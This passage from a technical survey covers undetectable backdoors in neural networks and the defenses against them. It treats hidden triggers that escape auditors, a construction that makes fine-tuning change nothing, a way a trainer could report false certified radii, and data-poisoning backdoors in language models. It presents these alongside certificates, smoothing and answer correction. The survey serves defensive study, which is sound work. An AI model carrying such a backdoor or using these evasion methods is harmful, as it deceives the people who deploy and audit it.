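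Bogdanov and colleagues measure the remaining difference between backdoored and honest models by the *total variation distance*, the largest gap, over all tests, between how often a test flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones. They prove that this distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also give a fast test that achieves roughly this gap, so the bound can't be much lower.

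They define the *strength* of the backdoor as a ratio. It compares how close an outsider can bring the outputs of two different inputs with how close the key holder can. The strength is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. For an input of 10,000 numbers and a first layer with 100 outputs, √(m/n) is 0.1, so the best possible test would flag backdoored models at most about 10 percentage points more often than honest ones. The strength would be around 10²⁷ divided by β. But β can grow quickly with depth. With leaky ReLU units at their usual setting, each layer can multiply it by 100, so ten layers could bring the strength down to about 10⁷.

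#### The image experiment

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grayscale images of clothes. They trained a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. A simple classifier using these lists correctly identified about 89 percent of the test images, compared with at most about 84 percent for purely linear models. When they added the key to a picture of an ankle boot, the altered picture's list was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's list was.

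The theorem guarantees very little for a network of this size. The first layer had 784 inputs and 256 outputs, so √(m/n) is about 0.57, and the bound would allow a test that flags 60 percent of backdoored models and only 3 percent of honest ones. The bound on strength also guarantees nothing, since 2^(n/m) is only about 8 and √(nm) is about 448. Bogdanov and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and leave the actual distance for future work.

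Bogdanov and colleagues also tested single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted key made the layer's output hundreds of millions of times smaller than the best result from three search methods run without the key. But these keys were so strong that layers without a planted key would almost never have anything like them, so an auditor with unlimited computing power could detect them. Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient tests might still fail, but have not proved it.

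The bank's loan classifier would not meet the three conditions, because its last layers must reduce many numbers to one decision, which shrinks distances. The key would still work, and the first layer would be just as hard to tell from one without a backdoor. But the proof that outsiders can't do the same without the key would no longer hold, since they might find a weakness in the later layers.

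A trainer can also use a secret backdoor key honestly, to prove that it trained the model, since nobody else could feasibly have found such a key. This proof is part of the weights, unlike a signature in a separate file.

### Image classifiers that people already use

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) take a normally trained image classifier, add a hidden signal to the fully connected layers at its end, and cover the signal with random noise. They prove that if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can do much better than guessing at distinguishing the result from a copy of the classifier with only the noise added. This holds even if the test uses all the weights, including those of the original classifier.

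They tried it on three types of network and three sets of images. Across the nine combinations, the trigger made the networks assign between 60.8 and 99.6 percent of images to the attacker's chosen class. They also ran three well-known backdoor detectors on ten backdoored classifiers and ten noise-only copies for each combination. On average, the rates at which a detector flagged the two groups differed by only 0.12, where a difference of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect detection. One detector, UNICORN, reached a difference of 0.5 in two of the nine combinations.

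#### The noise-only copy

This result should worry an auditor only if the noise-only copy is a fair stand-in for an honestly trained model, and Choudhary and colleagues argue that it is. They prove that a small amount of noise barely changes the classifier's answers, so a copy with only noise has no backdoor, and a sound detector should not flag it. A detector that can't tell this copy from the backdoored model must either miss the backdoor or wrongly flag the copy.

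Eggen and colleagues raise the serious objection that weights with added noise do not occur naturally. Publishers do not normally add noise to the last layers of a finished classifier, so an auditor could reject every model that shows signs of it and rarely harm an honest publisher. The theorem does not rule out a test for the noise itself. An auditor who has the original classifier can compare the two files and see that somebody has changed the weights. The auditor would not know whether the noise hides anything, but would have good reason to use the original instead.

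The argument is stronger if the trainer can offer an innocent reason for the noise, or if the recipient has never seen an untouched version of the model. The auditor then has to judge whether unusual weights are suspicious without knowing what that model's normal weights would look like.

In the experiments, accuracy might also reveal the backdoor. The noise-only copies stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the original classifiers, but the backdoored ones lost up to 9.1 points. On one set of images, the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, fell from 94.3 to 85.2 percent. A recipient that knows what this network usually scores would be suspicious. Vision Transformers lost only 0.2 to 1.4 points, so a simple accuracy check would probably miss their backdoors. The theorem implies that such gaps must eventually shrink as networks grow, but it does not give the size at which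 this happens.

#### Using directions the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise. Any network that can tell two classes apart has learned directions in its internal activity that separate them, and their method strengthens one of these. On ordinary photographs and three sets of medical images, the altered networks assigned triggered images to the chosen class 85 to 100 percent of the time. Accuracy fell by at most 9 percentage points on ResNet-18 and 3 on Vision Transformers. Neural Cleanse, a common detector, found none of the 16 backdoors.

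They conjecture that no practical test can find this backdoor, but they have no proof. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that ordinary training produces, and nobody has one. Their results also show that a trainer sometimes gains little by adding the backdoor, because the clean network is already easy to fool. The same altered images fooled the clean Vision Transformer 96 percent of the time in one case, but not at all in another.

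### What the proofs assume

| Backdoor | Models it covers | Tests that the proof rules out | Assumption behind the hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine units | One hidden layer with random weights that training never changes | Efficient tests with more than a negligible advantage | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU units | One hidden layer with random weights that training never changes | Efficient tests whose advantage does not shrink to zero | Sparse PCA is hard |
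| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random first layer that training never changes | All tests with an advantage above about √(m/n) | None |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Efficient tests whose advantage over a noise-only copy does not shrink to zero | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and Vision Transformers | None | Conjecture only |

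Cryptographers have studied lattice problems very closely because new encryption standards depend on them. The evidence that sparse PCA is hard to solve is weaker. Known algorithms solve it faster than exhaustive search, though still too slowly to count as efficient. Choudhary and colleagues say that the existence of these algorithms prevents a proof that the auditor's advantage is negligible.

AI systems have begun to settle mathematical questions that had been open for decades, so assumptions of this kind could fail sooner than their age suggests. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that neural networks had not broken any standardized cryptographic primitive and that nobody expected them to. This is reassuring about lattice problems, but not about sparse PCA or planted clique, which no encryption standard uses. An efficient algorithm for planted clique would remove the main evidence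 that sparse PCA is hard, and an efficient algorithm for sparse PCA would expose the backdoors that rely on it. A proof that P does not equal NP would not establish these assumptions, because it concerns the hardest cases of a problem and these backdoors need typical cases to be hard.

If somebody found a fast way to solve lattice problems, auditors could detect the cosine backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. They still could not tell a model with the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues from an honest one, because if they could find a key in its first layer, they could find one in an honest model too. But the trainer would lose its advantage, since everyone else could also find keys.

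### Language models

None of these theorems covers a large language model that a company has trained in the usual way. In the networks of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer draws the hidden weights at random and never changes them. Language models also start with random weights, but training then adjusts nearly all of them many thousands of times, and it is an open question whether a white-box undetectable backdoor in the starting weights could survive this. The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues requires a first layer that stays random and later layers that do not greatly shrink the distances between inputs. Choudhary and colleagues proved their theorem for any task but tested it only on images, and it is unclear whether suitable triggers exist for text.

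In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built another kind of backdoor by placing cryptographic functions inside a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. No efficient auditor can find an input that triggers this backdoor, even with access to all the weights. But Eggen and colleagues note that it is not fully white-box undetectable, so someone who inspects the weights carefully might notice that something is there. Much the same is true of the signature backdoor.

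Kalavasis and colleagues, also in 2024, achieved white-box undetectability for some neural networks and language models with *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites a program to conceal how it works without changing what it does. It guarantees only that two programs with the same behavior look alike after the rewriting, so the honest model must be obfuscated too. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the method far from practical because it is so inefficient. A recipient could also refuse any obfuscated model, since ordinary training does not produce one.

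## Certificates of robustness

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's output stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given input. For a classifier g, an input x and a radius r, it guarantees that

g(x′) = g(x)  for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

A certificate looks like the right tool against backdoors, because the recipient does not have to find the trigger or even suspect that one exists. The bank sees only the altered application x′, but it can compute a certificate around x′. If the original application lies within the certified radius, the model gives both the same answer, so the applicant gained nothing by altering it. The certificate does not guarantee that the answer is right.

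Most of the methods below measure distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 could alter one pixel by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

An exact method would determine whether any harmful change exists within the radius. That problem is NP-hard for neural networks, so practical methods are conservative. They either prove that the input is safe or decline to answer, and they sometimes decline when the input is safe.

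### Bounding the output over a region

Suppose a network's answer is the sign of a score f(x). If the score changes by at most K per unit of distance between inputs, K is called a Lipschitz bound, and the answer cannot change within a radius of |f(x)|/K around x. With a score of 0.6 and K = 2, the radius is 0.3.

The simplest way to get K is to multiply the bounds of the separate layers, but the product is often far too high. If each of 20 layers can stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.5, the product is about 3,300, even if the whole network never stretches a distance by more than a factor of 2. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) avoid this problem by building networks from layers that never increase distances, so K is 1. They trained such networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet, where most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. They had to leave out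 attention, a central component of current language models, because nobody has a straightforward Lipschitz bound for it.

Another method, CROWN, bounds the output near a particular input x and works on networks not designed for certification. It bounds each unit's output above and below with straight lines. For example, if the input z of a ReLU unit can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the unit's output never exceeds 0.75(z + 1). That line is exact at both ends of the interval but too high in between, which is why CROWN sometimes fails to certify a safe input. Working backward through the layers, CROWN combines these lines to bound the network's output by a linear function of its input. The largest value of that function over a small box around x is easy to compute.

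Both methods need the weights, and a recipient that has them can do the whole calculation itself.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs only the model's answers. It turns any classifier f into a classifier g, which makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs f on them, and returns the most common answer. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (here a noise level, not a signature).

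Cohen and colleagues proved how far g's answer is guaranteed to hold. Let p be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy of x. If p is more than one half, g gives the same answer everywhere within

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

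The proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with p. Moving the input from x to x′ shifts the noisy copies, and the probability of the original answer falls fastest if f's boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. Even then, after a move of length s, that probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), where Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point. In the example, a move of length 1 can cut the probability from 0.99 to about 0.63, which is still a majority. A move of 1.2 can cut it to 0.47, so g might change its answer.

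The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it holds even if a dishonest trainer built f. But the certificate applies to g, so the recipient must use g to make its decisions.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the recipient estimates it. In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to find a value that p almost certainly exceeds. This leaves at most a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate is false. Estimating p also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, p might be slightly below 1, so the procedure can certify no more than about 3.8σ.

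The repeated runs are slow. Each ImageNet certificate took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 images this way at more than 1,500 GPU hours. *RRISE* proposes training a second network to predict the votes, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also replaces many of the full calculations with faster estimates. The guarantees from both methods hold on average over inputs like those used for calibration. This makes them weaker against backdoors, because a triggered input is deliberately unlike ordinary ones. A bank that distrusts its trainer has good reason to run the full calculation, at least on large loans.

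### The forged-certificate argument

Checking every application separately is slow, so the bank might prefer to test the classifier once, on delivery, and confirm that it is robust everywhere. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors defeat any such test. The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose an ideal training method, Train, always produces classifiers with no adversarial examples within distance γ.
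2. Suppose Train has an undetectable backdoor whose triggers are no larger than γ.
3. Every input to a backdoored classifier then has an adversarial neighbor, because the key holder can flip the answer with a change of at most γ.
4. Let C be any efficient test that is meant to accept robust classifiers and reject others. To be useful, it must accept most of what Train produces, say 99 classifiers in 100.
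5. Because the backdoor is undetectable, C also accepts about 99 in 100 of the backdoored classifiers, none of which is robust at any input.

The argument shows that a classifier can pass a general test of robustness without being robust, but not that anyone can forge a mathematical proof. If the bank correctly computes a CROWN certificate for one application, no trigger within the certified distance can change the answer, whatever Snoogle did to the model. Smoothing gives the same guarantee, except for a small chance that an unlucky sample makes the certificate wrong.

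Smoothing protects the bank only if the bank adds the noise and counts the votes itself. Suppose instead that Snoogle runs the smoothed classifier on its own machines and returns each decision with a certified radius. Snoogle could put a signature check in front of the classifier, so that triggered applications skip the vote. Ordinary queries would still return the right answer and a plausible radius, but the radius would be false for any application close to a triggered one.

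#### How far the argument reaches

The argument's scope depends on whether the tester can see the weights. If the tester can only query the model, the argument applies to every training method, because the signature backdoor works with all of them. When a non-replicable backdoor is placed in an otherwise robust classifier, searching for adversarial examples also fails, because any adversarial pair would have to include a forged signature.

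When the tester can see the weights, the argument needs a white-box undetectable backdoor for a training method that produces robust classifiers, and the known constructions do not clearly supply one. The cosine-network backdoor works with any method of choosing the output weights, including methods designed for certified robustness. But those methods protect the last layer against small changes in its inputs, and the backdoor reverses the sign of all of them at once. Outsiders can also efficiently find adversarial examples in this type of network without the key, so the honest version is not robust either, and a good test could reject both versions.

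Conversely, suppose a recipient with the weights has an efficient way to produce valid certificates for most honest models from some training method. The recipient can then test for backdoors by trying to certify an ordinary input, because the attempt must fail if the input has a trigger within the radius. So no white-box undetectable backdoor with triggers that small, working on every input, can exist for that training method. The networks of Hu and colleagues are a natural candidate for this kind of protection, at least at the inputs and distances for which certificates usually succeed. Nothing comparable is available for a standard language model.

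### Proofs of robustness for hidden weights

Trainers often refuse to release their weights, so the recipient cannot run CROWN. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) address this in *Certified but Private* with a system called PANDA. The trainer commits to the weights, runs CROWN privately, and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it did the calculation correctly on the committed weights. The recipient learns the network's layout and that the answer is stable around a particular input, but does not learn the weights.

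The trainer does most of the computation outside the proof. CROWN may have to search for good lines to enclose each unit, but the proof only has to show that the chosen lines are valid. For a curved unit, it must show that a line stays above the curve over a whole interval, which it can do by checking at most four points. The gap between the line and the curve can be smallest only at an end of the interval or where the two have the same slope, and the S-shaped curves that networks commonly use have any given slope in at most two places.

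The largest networks that Zhong and colleagues tested had 2.9 million parameters and classified handwritten digits. Producing a proof for the ReLU version took 226 seconds on one processor core, and checking it took about 10 seconds. The proof was 17 megabytes. Running CROWN on the visible weights took less than half a second. The only earlier system that Zhong and colleagues found suitable for direct comparison, FairProof, handles networks of about 100 parameters.

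For the bank, this replaces Snoogle's word with evidence. Snoogle cannot produce a valid proof for an application if a trigger within the stated distance would change the answer. There are several limits:

- Each proof covers one input and one distance. A thousand applications a day would take about 63 hours of processor time on the largest network, though a loan classifier could be much smaller.
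- The proof concerns a version of the network with rounded numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the original. In the tests, PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had certified, but Zhong and colleagues have no proof that rounding is always harmless. Another 2026 system, Azkaban, does prove this, with slower and larger proofs.
- The published program uses simpler versions of the cryptographic tools that do not fully hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the full versions would make proving slower by only a small constant factor.
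- CROWN also fails on some safe inputs, so Snoogle could blame the method whenever it failed to produce a proof.

The bank also needs to know that its decisions come from the committed network and not from another one, which takes a separate proof.

### Smoothing as a defense

A recipient that can run the model can smooth it without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed this defense for models that output a score between −1 and 1. The recipient replaces the score h(x) with the average score h̃(x) over noisy copies of x, and the averages at any two inputs x and y satisfy

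|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖

where e√2 is about 3.84. This holds for any h, however maliciously the trainer designed it. By contrast, the method of Cohen and colleagues gives a useful radius only where f's votes clearly favor one answer, which cannot happen close to the boundary between two answers.

The bound on the accuracy lost to smoothing depends on an assumption about the task, not the model. If the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the inputs are spread evenly over a d-dimensional region, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error. The recipient can also use its own data to measure the smoothed model's error.

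The theorem gives little protection to models with an ordinary number of inputs. In one of the paper's examples, L is at most 1/d^(3/4), the original average error is ε, and σ is ε·d^(1/4). Smoothing then at most triples the error, and the output moves by no more than 0.25 for changes smaller than about ε·d^(1/4)/15. With 10,000 inputs and an error of 0.05, that distance is about 0.03. If the inputs are zeros and ones, flipping one of them is a change of size 1. The distance grows with d, but at the same error it would take billions of inputs to cover a single flip.

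The experiments of Cohen and colleagues are a better guide to what smoothing achieves in practice. On ImageNet, they measured how often the smoothed classifier was right, and how often it was both right and certified at a given radius:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy | Radius | Right and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

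Even these figures require the trainer's cooperation, because f must classify noisy images well and ordinary training does not teach it to. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for three earlier versions of smoothing on CIFAR-10. At a small radius, the share of images both correctly classified and certified was between 56 and 70 percent for networks trained on noisy images. For networks trained without noise it was between 10 and 13 percent, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. The bank can safely ask Snoogle to train with noise, because if Snoogle does not, the certificates remain valid and the bank will notice the lower accuracy.

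#### Larger triggers

Snoogle does learn from the request roughly how much noise the bank plans to use, and smoothing works only against triggers that are small compared with the noise. A trigger that changes 512 pixel values by one brightness level each has a size of about 0.09, well within the radii in the table. One that overwrites 64 pixel values can have a size of up to 8.

A single wrong pixel disabled the plain signature backdoor in the image experiments, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that a version with error-correcting codes, which allow a message to survive some damage, could tolerate noise much smaller than the trigger. If the bank raises σ in response, Snoogle can plan for a larger trigger, and the bank will eventually be adding so much noise that the classifier is useless on honest applications. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that recipients should catch large changes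 by other means. This is reasonable for photographs, where a person might see the damage, but less so for a long free-text field, where few people would question a string of odd characters.

Another weakness of smoothing is that it abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker can sometimes alter an input to make the vote close. On ordinary ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, it abstained 12 percent of the time with 100 noisy copies and 1 percent with 10,000. If the bank sends abstentions to a human reviewer, a key holder may still be able to choose which applications a human sees.

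### Different inputs that look the same

All of these certificates limit how much the output can change when the input changes a little. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues keeps the output almost the same when the input changes a lot, so it violates none of them. Even a classifier that ignores the application and approves every loan has a Lipschitz bound of 0 and a valid certificate of unlimited radius for every application.

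Networks with this backdoor can have tight Lipschitz bounds. The theorem even requires the layers after the first to have bounded sensitivity. Some researchers build this property into networks to certify robustness, but here it is one of the conditions that make the backdoor valuable.

Smoothing does not remove this backdoor either. Adding the key z to an input x barely changes the output of the first layer A. The same is true of every noisy copy, since A(x + z + t) is almost equal to A(x + t) for any noise t. The averages for the original and altered inputs are therefore almost the same.

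A bank that uses such a model to detect altered documents would want the opposite kind of certificate, a proof that very different documents always get clearly different outputs. No such proof can exist for these networks, because even honestly trained ones give nearly the same output for some very different inputs.

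## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A recipient that cannot tell whether its model has a backdoor can still try to disable any backdoor it may have. The computer scientist Or Zamir, who worked with Goldwasser on the 2022 proofs, compares this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

### Fine-tuning

Many recipients fine-tune a model on their own data. They might hope that this also destroys any backdoor, with far less work than training a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can make a backdoor that survives fine-tuning.

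Fine-tuning normally uses gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change to each weight alone would affect the loss, a measure of the model's error on the training examples. It then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. If tiny changes to a weight don't affect the loss, its gradient is zero and the weight doesn't change.

Most versions of the signature backdoor survive further training because small changes to the weights inside the check do not make it accept any input that the recipient can produce, so gradient descent does not change those weights.

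Goldwasser and colleagues also proved something more general. A trainer can turn any network N with d layers into a network N′ with d + 1 layers, larger only by a constant factor, such that

N′(x) = N(x) for every input x, and ∇ℓ(w) = 0 for every loss ℓ

where w is the list of all the weights in N′ and ∇ℓ(w) is the list of their gradients. Fine-tuning N′ changes nothing, however long it runs.

The proof places three copies of N side by side and adds a final unit that outputs their majority vote. Changing one weight in a copy can alter only that copy's vote, so the majority stays the same. The final unit's own weights can also change slightly without affecting the output. Since no small change to a single weight affects the output, every gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

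Someone who reads the weights would find the same block of numbers three times, followed by a voting unit, which ordinary training from random weights would not produce. The recipient could then delete two of the copies and fine-tune the third. Even a recipient that never inspects the weights might become suspicious, because fine-tuning would not reduce the loss on its new data at all. The theorem therefore matters mainly for recipients that fine-tune as a precaution and do not look at the results. A trainer who applied this rewrite to a white-box undetectable backdoor would make the model easy to tell from an honest one. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether those backdoors can survive fine-tuning without this rewrite.

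#### Results on image classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues measured how fine-tuning affects the backdoor they hid in the last layers of image classifiers. They retrained those layers for 20 passes over 390 to 730 clean images, a set about 1 percent the size of the original training set. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that each network assigned to the attacker's class, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows how often the same trigger fooled a network without the backdoor.

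| Images | Network | Before fine-tuning | After | No backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ConvNet | 99.5 | over 99 | 0.3 |
| | ResNet-18 | 93.5 | 40.3 | 1.8 |
| | Vision Transformer | 99.6 | over 99 | 18.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ConvNet | 75.5 | 71.1 | 28.6 |
| | ResNet-18 | 80.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| | Vision Transformer | 95.5 | 63.6 | 0.4 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | ConvNet | 75.0 | 4.9 | 11.6 |
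| | ResNet-18 | 60.8 | 21.9 | 2.8 |
| | Vision Transformer | 70.8 | 56.2 | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning essentially removed the backdoor in two of the nine cases, ResNet-18 on house numbers and the ConvNet on traffic signs. In the other seven, much of it remained, and the Vision Transformers kept most of theirs on all three sets of images. A recipient has no trigger to test with, so it cannot tell which row of the table applies to its own model.

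Accuracy recovered much faster. The backdoor had lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on house numbers by 9.1 percentage points, and a single pass of fine-tuning restored 7.7 of them. This is a problem for the recipient, because low accuracy was one of the few visible signs that somebody had tampered with these models, and fine-tuning can remove that sign while leaving the backdoor in place.

This was a light treatment, and more data or layers might remove more. According to *TARE* (2026), a study of how researchers measure the costs of backdoor defenses, whether a named defense removes a backdoor depends on the experimental setting, not the method. In one test that kept the model, attack and defense fixed, changing the amount of clean data brought the reported cost of the defense to zero. A good result on someone else's model is therefore weak evidence that a defense will work on one's own.

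### Correcting the answers

A different approach leaves the weights unchanged and never relies on the model's answer to the suspicious input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts it from research in the 1980s and 1990s on programs that correct their own errors. The approach works when the correct answers follow a simple pattern.

Suppose the correct credit score is a linear function of two numbers, income i in tens of thousands of dollars and requested amount a in thousands:

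score = 20 + 3i − 2a

The bank does not know this formula, only that the correct score is linear. An application with i = 4 and a = 10 should score 12, but Snoogle has arranged for the model to return 90. The bank does not ask about this application. It asks about two others that lie on a straight line with it:

- i = 5, a = 8: the model returns 19.
- i = 7, a = 4: the model returns 33.

Each step along the line adds 1 to income and subtracts 2 from amount, so these applications are one and three steps from the original. The score rises by 14 over the two steps between them, or 7 per step. Going back one step from 19 gives 12, the correct score.

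If the model is wrong about either of the two applications, the result will usually be wrong, so the bank repeats the calculation on many random lines and takes the median. Suppose the model is wrong on 5 percent of random applications. Each line then gives a wrong result at most 10 percent of the time. With 21 lines, which take 42 queries, the median is wrong only if at least 11 lines give wrong results, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 700,000.

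#### Choosing the points

The bank knows only that the model is right on most random applications, so each point it asks about must, taken alone, be a random application. Points picked evenly along a random line through the suspicious application do not meet this condition. Suppose there are 10 inputs and the possible applications fill a ball with the suspicious one at the center. Half of the points picked this way would be less than half the radius from the center, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 random applications are. Snoogle could make the model wrong throughout that inner region and barely affect its overall accuracy.

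Randomized smoothing queries the model at inputs near the suspicious one, so a trainer who wants to control a particular decision can corrupt the model's outputs on all the nearby inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this weakness by querying two points that are each uniformly random but lie on a line with the suspicious input. To defeat this method, the trainer would have to corrupt the outputs on a large share of all inputs, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal that.

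#### The guarantee

For a linear function of n inputs, the theorem assumes that applications are spread evenly over a bounded convex region (one without dents or holes). It also assumes that, on nearly all of them, both the correct scores and the model's answers are within δ/(20n) of what the theorem requires: the correct scores of a linear function, and the model's answers of the correct scores. Then there is a fixed function g, which does not depend on the model Snoogle delivered, such that for every application x* the corrected score y* satisfies

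Pr[ |y* − g(x*)| > δ ] ≤ negl(s)

where s is a security parameter that sets the number of lines. This covers applications that an attacker chose. The number of queries does not depend on n, and the method needs no labeled examples.

The MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) explain this kind of security by imagining someone who has the true data but has never seen the model. If that person could produce nearly the same answers as the corrected model, the answers cannot depend on a secret hidden in the model.

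The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own labeled data, but it has to assume that the correct scores are nearly linear. It does not have to assume that Snoogle is honest. The guarantee also covers misbehavior that needs no trigger. In one of the paper's examples, a tax authority's fraud detector always clears returns from people on a secret list and flags returns from people on another. Correction would remove this behavior too, if the task had the required structure.

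The method needs a very accurate model, because in many dimensions random points lie far from the suspicious input, and extending a line back to it magnifies small errors. For scores correct to within 1 point, a bank needs a model that is nearly always correct to within 0.005 with 10 input variables, and to within 0.00005 with 1,000. Snoogle can still place the score anywhere inside the allowed error. An improved method uses some labeled examples to measure and subtract the model's systematic error, assuming that the noise in the true scores is not malicious. The corrected scores are right on average, so Snoogle cannot push an applicant's expected score up or down. The improved method still magnifies errors by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n, where n is the number of input variables, so with 1,000 variables the improvement is only about a factor of two.

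#### More complicated functions

The line method also works for polynomials of degree d, with d + 1 points on each line. With n inputs, though, errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, which is roughly 700 million for 100 inputs and degree 3. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a loss of this general kind is unavoidable without further information, because two polynomials can be almost equal nearly everywhere and still differ by 1 at the center of the region.

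Another method works for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. Any such function can be written as a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of "yes" inputs in some group is odd or even. The method requires every parity in the sum to have a substantial weight. The bank queries the suspect model to find out which parities matter, then estimates their weights from its own labeled data and builds a new classifier. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so even an observer with unlimited computing power could detect almost no influence of Snoogle's choices on the result.

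The "sufficiently accurate" condition is strict. For decision trees of depth 7 on 128 random yes-or-no inputs, the theorem requires the model's error rate to be below 2 in a million. The bank would need millions of labeled examples to check that.

### Compared with training a new model

A bank with labeled data can always ignore Snoogle's model and train its own, so correction is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources. Correcting a linear function does, because it needs no labeled examples, while learning one from scratch needs at least about as many as there are input variables. But a bank with 10 input variables could fit a linear function to its past loans in a spreadsheet, so it would not have hired Snoogle.

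The savings are larger for harder functions. A polynomial of degree 3 in 100 inputs has 176,851 coefficients, so learning it could take a similar number of examples. Correction needs no examples and about 160 queries per decision if the bank uses 40 lines, but few trained models would be precise enough. For decision trees whose depth grows with the logarithm of n, correction takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that learning from random examples takes longer. That is the best theoretical case for correction, but it depends on the extreme accuracy described above and on evenly distributed inputs, which loan applications are not.

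### Why language models are out of reach

Correction works only if the right answers to other inputs determine the right answer to a given input. If the true function were a table with no pattern, knowing a million entries would not help predict the next. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that in this case querying the suspect model is no better than collecting about the same number of fresh examples.

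To correct a language model's answer to a prompt, a recipient would have to give it other prompts, each of which looks like random ordinary text, and calculate the right answer to the original prompt from the replies. Nobody knows how to do this. Paraphrasing the prompt is not enough, because a trainer could corrupt the model's outputs for every version of a question as easily as for a neighborhood of images. Many prompts also have no single correct answer. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any structure useful for this kind of correction.

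*Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that automatically searches for rules for recovering a function's value at one input from its values at random inputs. It found one for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve common in neural networks. Such a rule can correct errors in computing the sigmoid, but it cannot correct a network whose weights are malicious.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), study a defender who must decide whether a particular input triggers the backdoor. They chose this task because judging a model without an input to examine can be impossible. Defense succeeds for some kinds of function and fails for others. In their setting, the attacker chooses the function and the input arrives at random. The bank's situation is closer to the reverse, because Snoogle doesn't decide who repays a loan, but a fraudster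 chooses what to write on the application.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who backdoor a language model by poisoning its training data, labeling some examples as triggers and others as ordinary. Because the model learns the trigger rule from these examples, a recipient with as many labeled examples can run the same training procedure to recover the rule, then use it to block triggered prompts. If a rule is too hard to learn, as a signature check is without its key, poisoned data cannot install it.

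Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's recovery of the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the secret was a random key that made the rule hard to learn.

The recipient still needs a good supply of triggered prompts, which may be available only after an attack. The theorem also assumes that the attacker works only through the labels, so it does not apply when a dishonest trainer writes the weights directly or chooses the random numbers.

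## The trusting-trust compiler attack and reproducible builds

The tests, inspections and repairs described so far all work on the finished model. A recipient could instead ask for evidence about how the trainer made it. Software engineers have worked on the same problem since the 1970s, because most people who run a program did not build it.

Programmers write *source code*, which other programmers can read. A *compiler* is a program that translates source code into an *executable*, a long string of numbers that a processor can run. Reading the source code to check an executable for a backdoor helps only if the executable came from that source code and the compiler translated it faithfully.

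### A flaw that survives recompiling

Karger and Schell, two US Air Force officers, tested the security of the Multics operating system and reported the results in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974). They planted a trap door in the executable of one Multics routine. It gave full access to any program that supplied a 72-bit password, much like the secret-string version of the signature backdoor. Reading the source code would not reveal the trap door, but recompiling the routine would remove it. Honeywell, which made the system, removed it that way in 1973.

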